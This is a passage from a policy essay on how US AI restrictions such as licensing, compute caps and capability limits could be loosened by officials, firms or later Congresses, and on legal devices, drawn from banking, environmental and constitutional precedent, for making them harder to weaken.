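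The definition of superintelligence has the same problem, even though it contains no numbers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A model that equaled human experts in law, medicine and programming but surpassed them in nothing would meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition specifies what counts as a domain, or whether to compare the model with an average adult or the best specialist.

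Severe penalties could make such a ban narrower in practice. American courts may refuse to enforce a criminal law if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and they sometimes resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favor. A judge deciding whether to send an engineer to prison for 20 years would probably want clear proof that a model exceeded human performance in "most domains".

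Both summaries also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, whatever their scores on ordinary tasks. This capability is closer to the danger the sponsors want to prevent, but nobody can test for it directly. Officials would have to infer it from smaller experiments, and developers would dispute the inference.

### A ban on firms "principally engaged" in frontier training

Suppose Congress borrowed the wording of section 20 and banned firms from being "principally engaged" in training frontier models, and the agency interpreted this as using more than 25% of a firm's computing for such training. A developer that used 400 of its 1,000 units of computing for frontier training would be at 40%, which is over the limit.

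The developer could comply by cutting its training to 200 units or by expanding its other computing from 600 units to 1,200, which would make its 400 units of training 25% of the 1,600 total. It might expand by serving more chatbot customers or renting servers to other companies. Bank affiliates once made room for corporate underwriting in a similar way, by trading more government bonds.

The developer could also merge with a large cloud company. A group with 30,000 units of other computing could use up to 10,000 for frontier training, 25 times as much as the original developer could. The ban would therefore restrict specialized AI companies while barely affecting the largest technology groups, even if they trained more dangerous models.

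A revenue test like the Federal Reserve's would be even weaker, because training a model earns nothing until someone sells access to it. A company could devote 90% of its computing to training and report that all its revenue came from selling software. The agency could attribute part of that revenue to training, but it would have to choose the share, and companies would press for a small one.

### Counting what a company spends

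Ball and Ramakrishnan want AI laws to apply to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This definition only determines which companies a law covers, so Congress could combine it with a license requirement, a capability limit or just a duty to report.

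A fixed sum avoids the main flaw in the "principally engaged" test, because a company that spends $1.2 billion on frontier research is over the threshold no matter how much it spends on everything else. The approach also lets a law cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an employee.

Companies could still restructure to avoid it. A group might divide the $1.2 billion between two subsidiaries, because the sample wording, like California's compute test, does not mention affiliates. Firms could also classify engineers' salaries as product maintenance instead of research, or have a parent company undercharge its AI subsidiary for computing. Regulators could draw on tax authorities' decades of experience with similar tactics, although companies still use them.

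Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They also think legislators without technical training could follow those changes more easily. A spending threshold would still become less effective over time if the aim were to restrict a particular level of ability. If efficiency tripled each year, a company that the law did not cover could reproduce a model that cost $900 million to train for about $100 million two years later.

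Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in exempting smaller companies, because regulators have limited time and expertise and the rules would burden new firms. Their approach suits a law meant to monitor whichever companies are at the frontier better than it suits a permanent ban on dangerous models, since a $100 million model may be just as dangerous as the $900 million model it copies.

### Constitutional limits on licensing

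Requiring a license to release a model may restrict speech. The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block expression before it happens. In 1996 a federal court applied this principle in the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a license to publish his encryption software abroad. It held that the software's source code was speech. The case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

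Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They expect courts to allow licensing of model releases if applicants get fair procedures. They think a system that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

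Fair procedures can also make a license requirement easier to weaken. In cases about film censorship and business permits, the Supreme Court has required officials to decide quickly and give applicants prompt access to a judge. An agency with too few staff might miss its deadlines or approve models it had barely examined. If the act treated a missed deadline as approval, Congress could weaken the requirement by cutting the agency's budget.

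*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that Congress set deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a developer appealing a refusal may deploy its model in the meantime, under temporary safeguards. The rule on deployment during appeals would matter most for companies that publish their models' weights, because a court that upholds the refusal cannot recover copies people have already downloaded.

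Frazier also examines proposals for a private body to certify AI models. It would be patterned on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Private experts might update their tests faster than a government agency. But in 2024 the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI regulator that blocked models would face the same objection, and agency review would slow it down.

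Frazier prefers several specialized evaluators, each supervised by an existing agency. He recognizes that developers might look for the most lenient one, and wants a federal minimum standard to prevent that. The history of stockbroker regulation gives some reason for optimism, because that regime became stricter over time. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after gaps appeared in the industry's self-regulation.

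A compute cap may be easier to defend in court than licensing because it applies equally to every developer and doesn't let an official approve one model and reject another because of the text it might produce. Developers could still argue that the cap unlawfully restricts their research.

### Which routes stay open

State preemption does not threaten a federal restriction, which leaves six of the seven routes.

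| Route | License | Cap on training compute | Limit on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefining a term | A major update no longer counts as a new model | Generated data no longer count as training | A cheated task no longer counts as completed |
| Using exemption authority | Officials exempt "low-risk" models | Only if the act allows exemptions | Only if the act allows exemptions |
| Approving case by case | Each approval becomes a precedent for the next | Not available | Officials accept a developer's favorable test results |
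| Non-enforcement | Releases without a license are easy to spot, but careless reviews are not | Officials never inspect training records | Officials never test the model |
| Restructuring by firms | An unlicensed company modifies a licensed model | Two companies each do part of the training | A company combines several weaker models |
| A changed world | Reviews fail to cover new dangers, unless officials update them | The cap permits more capable models each year | Tests stop measuring the ability that Congress meant |

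A legislature that mainly distrusts future officials would do better to write a compute cap into the act, because officials could not raise the cap by granting approvals. However, the cap would lose force as algorithms improve, perhaps within a few years. If the legislature worries more about changes in technology, licensing is the better choice, since officials can respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. A capability limit targets the danger most directly, but it currently depends on tests whose results can be as far apart as 11 and 270 hours.

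Congress could combine a licensing regime with a capability limit by requiring licenses for all advanced models and banning any training run above a higher fixed cap. Even if approvals became routine, the cap would stop the largest runs. The combination works only if different people control the two parts. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the secretary who runs the licensing department would also adjust the compute threshold, so one lenient secretary could both make approvals easier and reduce the number of models that need them.

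## Can a legislature protect an AI restriction from later weakening?

If Congress passed a strict AI licensing law, the next Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, and nothing in the first act could prevent that. Congress has much more control over officials and judges, because they have to work with the text it gives them.

### The rule against binding successors

Ohio's legislature once declared Canfield the "permanently established" seat of Mahoning County, and a later legislature moved the seat elsewhere. The Supreme Court allowed the move in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) quotes the Court's reasoning that each legislature has the same power to repeal laws as its predecessors had to enact them.

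Congress cannot even require later Congresses to use particular words when they change a law. An old federal statute keeps earlier penalties in force for past crimes unless a new act "expressly" changes them. In a 2012 case about cocaine sentences, the majority and the dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that such a requirement does not bind a later Congress.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that legislatures should be able to bind their successors. They imagine an act that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the voting requirement itself. A simple majority therefore could not remove the requirement first and then lift the ban. Posner and Vermeule think such laws would make government more predictable and its promises more credible. For example, a state could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that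 a simple majority could not cancel the debt.

Posner and Vermeule also compare entrenchment, which makes a law harder to repeal, with sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date. Both constrain later legislators, who must act to keep a law with a sunset clause and can't end an entrenched law by an ordinary vote. Because sunset clauses are generally accepted, Posner and Vermeule see no principled reason to reject entrenchment.

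Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that the Constitution's original meaning forbids such entrenchment, which would let a bare majority pass what amounts to a constitutional amendment. They would generally approve of entrenching a measure only if it had to pass by the same supermajority needed to repeal it, because a supermajority requirement should produce better laws. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce an entrenched law, and warns that interest groups would abuse the power to entrench laws.

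Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, considers the dispute largely academic for Congress. The Constitution lets each house make its own rules, so a later Congress could ignore an "unrepealable" act and still make valid law. Congress can only make change harder, which he calls soft entrenchment. In 2011, for example, Congress capped much of federal spending for ten years and ordered automatic cuts if a later Congress exceeded the caps. It relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

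A ban on repeal would also leave open most of the ways a restriction can be weakened. Posner and Vermeule admit that legislators could get around the bicycle law by defining a bicycle as a vehicle made before 1900, telling the park police to concentrate on litter, or reopening the park as a "recreational area". They reply that judges routinely deal with such evasion. But redefinition, non-enforcement and restructuring also weakened several of the financial limits, and judges often did not stop it.

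An agency has less freedom than a later Congress because it has only the powers that statutes give it. Congress can forbid an agency to raise a compute threshold, and courts can enforce that ban until Congress changes the act. The devices below limit agencies in the same way. A later Congress can still repeal the restriction, but people who want a weaker law have to seek it through an open vote.

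### Leaving officials less to decide

A legislature can make a restriction harder to redefine by putting a defined term or a number in the act, as the Federal Reserve Board found when it lost two cases over plain statutory wording in the 1980s. It can also make it harder for firms to restructure around a definition by counting related companies together, as New York's RAISE Act does. But it cannot easily stop a fixed number from becoming outdated.

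Refusing all exemptions is risky too, because one hard case can create pressure to repeal the whole act. The Endangered Species Act allows exemptions but makes them hard to get. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish. Congress then created a committee of seven, mostly senior federal officials, which could exempt a project only if at least five members agreed and there was no reasonable alternative. The committee refused to exempt the dam, and it granted only two exemptions in its first 40 years.

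In 1979, Congress used a spending bill to override the Endangered Species Committee, which had refused to exempt the Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act. The act also provides an easier way to get an exemption, because the committee must grant any that the secretary of defense finds necessary for national security. The same clause in an AI law could exempt most of the leading developers, since they sell to the military or hope to.

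An expiry date makes it harder for exemptions to accumulate. If each exemption lasts a year and the developer must prove its case again to renew it, an approval from 2029 is less useful as a precedent in 2032. But renewal could become a formality, especially if the agency has few staff and hundreds of applications.

Congress can also let an agency tighten a rule but not loosen it, as it did for appliance efficiency. For AI, it could let the agency lower a compute threshold but not raise it. This prevents a new president's appointees from undoing their predecessors' work. The approach suits numerical limits better than test methods, because a new set of tests might be stricter about cyberattacks but more lenient about biological weapons.

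### Rules that take effect if the agency does nothing

Delay usually helps the companies that a new law is meant to restrict, because they can carry on as before until the agency writes its rules. In 1984 Congress, frustrated that the EPA had issued its first hazardous waste rules two years late, changed the law on hazardous waste so that delay would hurt the companies instead.

The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 required the EPA to decide which wastes companies could safely bury and under what conditions, with deadlines ranging from 24 to 66 months. If the EPA missed a deadline, the act in most cases banned companies from burying that waste at all. For one group of wastes, the U.S. Code sets the ban to take effect 32 months after November 8, 1984. Lawyers call such a default a "hammer", and it meant that companies that wanted to keep burying waste needed the EPA to finish its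 work.

A second hammer covered businesses that produced small amounts of waste. If the EPA had no rules for them by March 31, 1986, they would have to follow requirements that Congress had written, such as sending their waste only to approved facilities.

When the president signed the bill, the EPA (1984) mentioned its "numerous tight deadlines" and many requirements that would take effect automatically. The agency published its rules for small producers a week before the deadline. It issued the first land disposal rules one day early, in November 1986, and the last on the day of the deadline, in May 1990. That is an unusually good record for an agency with a history of missed deadlines, and the threat of a ban probably explains much of it.

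A hammer makes an agency act but doesn't ensure that it acts well. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council* (1989), the D.C. Circuit said that Congress had prohibited the burial of certain wastes except in narrow circumstances that the EPA would define. The agency therefore still shaped the exceptions. Hammers also draw staff away from work that has none. By the early 1990s, people running the program thought getting factories to produce less waste should come first, but the act set no hammer for that.

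Agencies sometimes weaken the default that a law imposes when they miss a deadline. The Clean Air Act requires factories to apply for individual limits if the EPA misses its deadline for certain pollution standards. When the EPA missed the deadline in 2002, it gave factories two more years to complete their applications, and shortened the delay only after an environmental group sued.

Congress could write an AI law that bans the release of new models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the agency has not issued a testing standard by a certain date. This would stop officials from weakening the law by never writing the rules, but it would not make them inspect anyone afterward.

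### Letting outsiders see and object

Nobody can challenge a waiver that officials keep secret. The Comptroller granted one in July 2000, when he let banks buy shares. Congress could provide that no exemption or interpretive letter protects a company until the agency has published it with reasons. Companies would then insist on publication, because an unpublished letter would not protect them. The agency could still remove dangerous technical details. The main gap is non-enforcement, which produces no document to publish, so the act could also require a yearly list of released models and the checks officials carried out on each.

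Publication helps more if readers can sue. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has let citizens sue polluters, and sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty. The Clean Water Act has a similar provision. When federal enforcement of that law fell in the early 1980s, environmental groups brought many cases themselves, using discharge reports that factories had to file. People who fished or swam in the polluted rivers had standing to sue.

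Few people have such a clear connection to an untested AI model, and Congress cannot create standing just by writing "any person may sue". It can instead offer a reward for suing. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted this in 2000, reasoning that the government had assigned part of its own claim to the person suing. An AI law could let an engineer who knows that her employer skipped a test sue for a share of the penalty. But in 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that letting private people sue for the government under the False Claims Act unconstitutionally bypasses the president.

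A legislature can require two agencies to approve each exemption, so that companies have to persuade both. Congress did this in 2010 for the limits on banks' dealings with their affiliates. The protection is weaker now that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies under *Trump v. Slaughter*, since one person may control both approvals. Congress cannot give itself the second approval, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule an official's decision only by passing a law. But it can require an agency to report a proposed exemption and wait 60 days, which gives opponents time to organize.

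Outside verifiers can reveal violations that officials would prefer to overlook, but only if they are independent in practice. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Illinois's AI law, by contrast, lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

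Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests having customers help with enforcement. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose what they know about the risks. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The government could then stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. The scheme would spread enforcement across thousands of companies, so a shortage of inspectors would matter less. It would not help if officials declined to penalize anyone or registered every model.

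### Money, voters and treaties

Funding an agency with fees from the industry, as New York does for its new AI office, protects it from budget cuts. But the agency may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay. Secure funding also doesn't help if the agency's head doesn't want to use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement that the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In 2025, the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the coming quarter, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

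Voters in some states can pass laws that legislators may not freely change. California's legislature can amend a voter initiative only if voters approve the change or the initiative allows it. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires state approval of many insurance rates and lets the legislature amend it only to further its purposes. Legislators later exempted companies that sell surety bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will finish a job. The California Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1995.

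An AI initiative with the same wording would be hard for the legislature to weaken, though Congress could still preempt it and state officials could enforce it poorly. Companies can use initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them treat their drivers as contractors. Legislators need a seven-eighths vote to amend it.

A treaty would give the United States a reason not to weaken a restriction, because other countries might abandon theirs in response. It gives less legal protection, because American courts follow a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

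The treaty on the ozone layer banned the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that its members approved. In 2006, a US court found that the Natural Resources Defense Council had standing to challenge the EPA's exemptions, but ruled that the members' decisions were not law it could enforce. American officials still had to justify their exemptions to the other members, and the exemptions shrank until the last one ended in 2016.

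### Interests that defend a restriction

A law can also last because repealing it would anger people with political influence. Social Security, the American public pension, has no special legal protection. As Levinson and Sachs explain, older Americans were not a powerful group before Congress created the program in 1935. The program gave them an income to defend, and politicians learned not to threaten it. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment. Governments can also entrench a policy, they note, by weakening its opponents or by moving decisions to an institution that its supporters are likely to control.

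In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked why some reforms last longer than others. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but its benefits were spread so thinly that no organized group defended it, and Congress soon added new breaks. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted because it divided the industry, and the airlines could no longer lobby together for a return to protected fares.

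William Eskridge and John Ferejohn use the term "superstatutes" for a few laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, that politicians treat almost as part of the Constitution. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), an essay on their work, says they trace such laws to successful social movements. No AI law has support on that scale. Even a superstatute can lose much of its force in court. In 2006 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to renew the Voting Rights Act, and in 2013 the Supreme Court disabled one of its main provisions.

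A narrower group may be enough to defend a technical rule. Since 2005 Congress has required fuel companies to sell a minimum amount of renewable fuel, most of it corn ethanol. When the EPA exempted dozens of small refineries during the first Trump administration, ethanol producers could sue because they had lost sales. They won in an appeals court, although the Supreme Court reversed part of that decision in 2021 over the meaning of the word "extension" in the statute. An AI testing requirement could create similar defenders among testing laboratories, auditors and insurers.

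These groups defend their income, and doing so may not serve the law's purpose. Ethanol producers support the fuel requirement even though researchers dispute whether corn ethanol reduces greenhouse gas emissions. Testing laboratories might likewise lobby to keep an expensive test that no longer detects anything dangerous.

### One clause, redrafted

Suppose a bill contains this clause: "Developers shall adequately test high-risk models before release. The agency may define these terms by rule and may waive this section in the public interest." Officials could make it ineffective within a few months. The table gives replacement wording for each part of the clause.

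| Original | Stronger version | What the change prevents |
|---|---|---|
| "high-risk models" | "models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations by affiliates and operations used to generate training data" | The agency decides that few models are high-risk, or a developer divides the training between two companies |
| "may define these terms by rule" | "may lower this number but may not raise it" | A later administration exempts most models by raising the threshold |
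| "before release" | "before anyone outside the company can use the model by any means" | The agency decides that online access is not a release |
| "adequately test" | "pass the agency's current safety tests, run by a laboratory that the agency selects by lot and pays from developers' fees" | The developer runs an easy test or hires a friendly laboratory |
| No deadline | "The agency shall update the tests every two years. If it misses the date, nobody may release a new covered model until it does" | The agency leaves outdated tests in place |
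| "may waive this section in the public interest" | "may exempt one named model for up to a year if the developer proves that the model cannot cause mass casualties, and a second agency agrees" | Officials exempt a whole class of models, or exemptions become permanent |
| No publication | "No exemption or interpretation takes effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it with reasons" | Officials loosen the rule privately |
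| No outside enforcement | "State attorneys general may sue violators, and an employee who reports a violation receives a share of any penalty" | The federal government stops bringing cases |

The stronger clause still lets the agency decide what the tests contain. Officials could make them easy to pass, and a court would probably defer to their technical judgment. Congress could at least require the tests to cover certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

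Some of the changes also create new problems. A badly timed government shutdown could trigger the ban on new releases. Only Congress can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations, so if most harmless models exceed it by 2032, the agency would have to consider hundreds of yearly exemptions until Congress acts. The clause also lets developers use an untested model inside the company, so a legislature worried about AI systems building their successors would need a different rule.

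### Should the law be this hard to loosen?

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would prefer no such clause. He argues that lawmakers have reacted too quickly to new technologies since the printing press, and that the resulting laws freeze early designs, discourage experiments and protect established companies. General rules against fraud and negligence have lasted much longer because judges can apply them to new facts. He also warns that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often issue informal guidance instead.

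That warning applies to the devices above. Requiring officials to publish, wait and get a second agency's agreement could push them toward informal decisions or delay an urgent tightening of the law. Mark and Scher, who favor approval of AI models before release, also worry that agencies' procedures are too slow for AI. Congress could apply the extra steps only to decisions that loosen the law. Fixed rules would still adapt badly to a sudden change, because entrenched law tends to change only in small steps, as Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*.

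Critics of entrenchment also point out that later legislators will know more than today's. This objection is strong for AI, because nobody can say which dangers will matter in ten years. Doran thinks neither flexibility nor commitment is always better. A government that borrows money benefits from a firm promise to repay, but it needs room to adjust when threats to national security change. AI safety looks more like the national security case, which counts against writing many details into an act.

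Another risk is that the largest developers will help write the protected rules. They can afford laboratory fees and yearly applications more easily than a new competitor can, so they might support a strict law and then oppose any attempt to simplify it. Fees proportional to revenue would reduce this advantage, as would free standard tests from the agency.

Later majorities also have a claim to be heard. The devices in this section leave them more say than Posner and Vermeule's proposal does, because Congress can repeal them by an ordinary vote. In practice, though, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a restriction that officials cannot loosen may stay in force after most voters have turned against it. A president who campaigned on looser AI rules could fairly object, but opponents could answer that winning an election does not give a president the power to change a statute alone.

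The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that some harms cannot be undone. Mark and Scher note that governments usually regulate after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think waiting may not work for AI, because people might be unable to recover control from a system more intelligent than they are. But delaying AI development can also do permanent harm, if a banned model would have helped cure a fatal disease. The argument therefore supports strong protection for a few limits meant to prevent catastrophes, but is much less convincing for rules on, say, the format of a safety report.

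Congress can also protect the procedure for changing a number, such as a compute threshold, instead of the number itself. Hadfield argues more generally that AI law should set up institutions that can produce rules, since nobody yet knows what all the rules should be. An act could require an expert body to recommend a new threshold every year and publish its evidence, and require the agency to give written reasons if it departs from the recommendation. Officials could still correct mistakes in either direction, but not without the public knowing.

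Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that registration should begin just above the size of the largest existing model, and expected the threshold to change over time. That formula suits a register meant to show the government what is new, but it would not suit a ban, because a dangerous model would become legal once larger ones appeared.

Sunset clauses are a simpler way to correct mistakes, since a law that expires after five years forces Congress to reconsider it. But opponents can then end the law just by blocking a vote to renew it. The 1994 federal ban on many semiautomatic "assault weapons" expired in 2004 without a vote to repeal it. For an AI law, Congress could put the expiry date on the exemptions and let the basic duty continue, or it could require a review every five years and keep the restriction in force until Congress acted on the results.

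The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that stood in the way of a product. The company would have to explain how it would limit risks to health, safety and consumers. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

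Supporters of such waivers have a reasonable case. A regulation may assume that a person is driving the car or reading the scan, and a supervised trial can show whether the rule still makes sense when AI does the work. Trials also give legislators evidence where they would otherwise have to guess. Utah has run a smaller waiver program since 2024.

But almost every design choice in Cruz's bill would make regulations easier to weaken. The agency that wrote the regulation would normally have 90 days to respond to a waiver request, and the White House office would treat silence as agreement, so cutting the agency's staff would lead to more waivers. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office. After ten years, a company could have built a large business on its waiver, as the swaps dealers did on their exemption from the futures law. A safer version would treat silence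 as refusal, require publication of every trial's results, and end each waiver after two years unless the agency had changed the rule for everyone.
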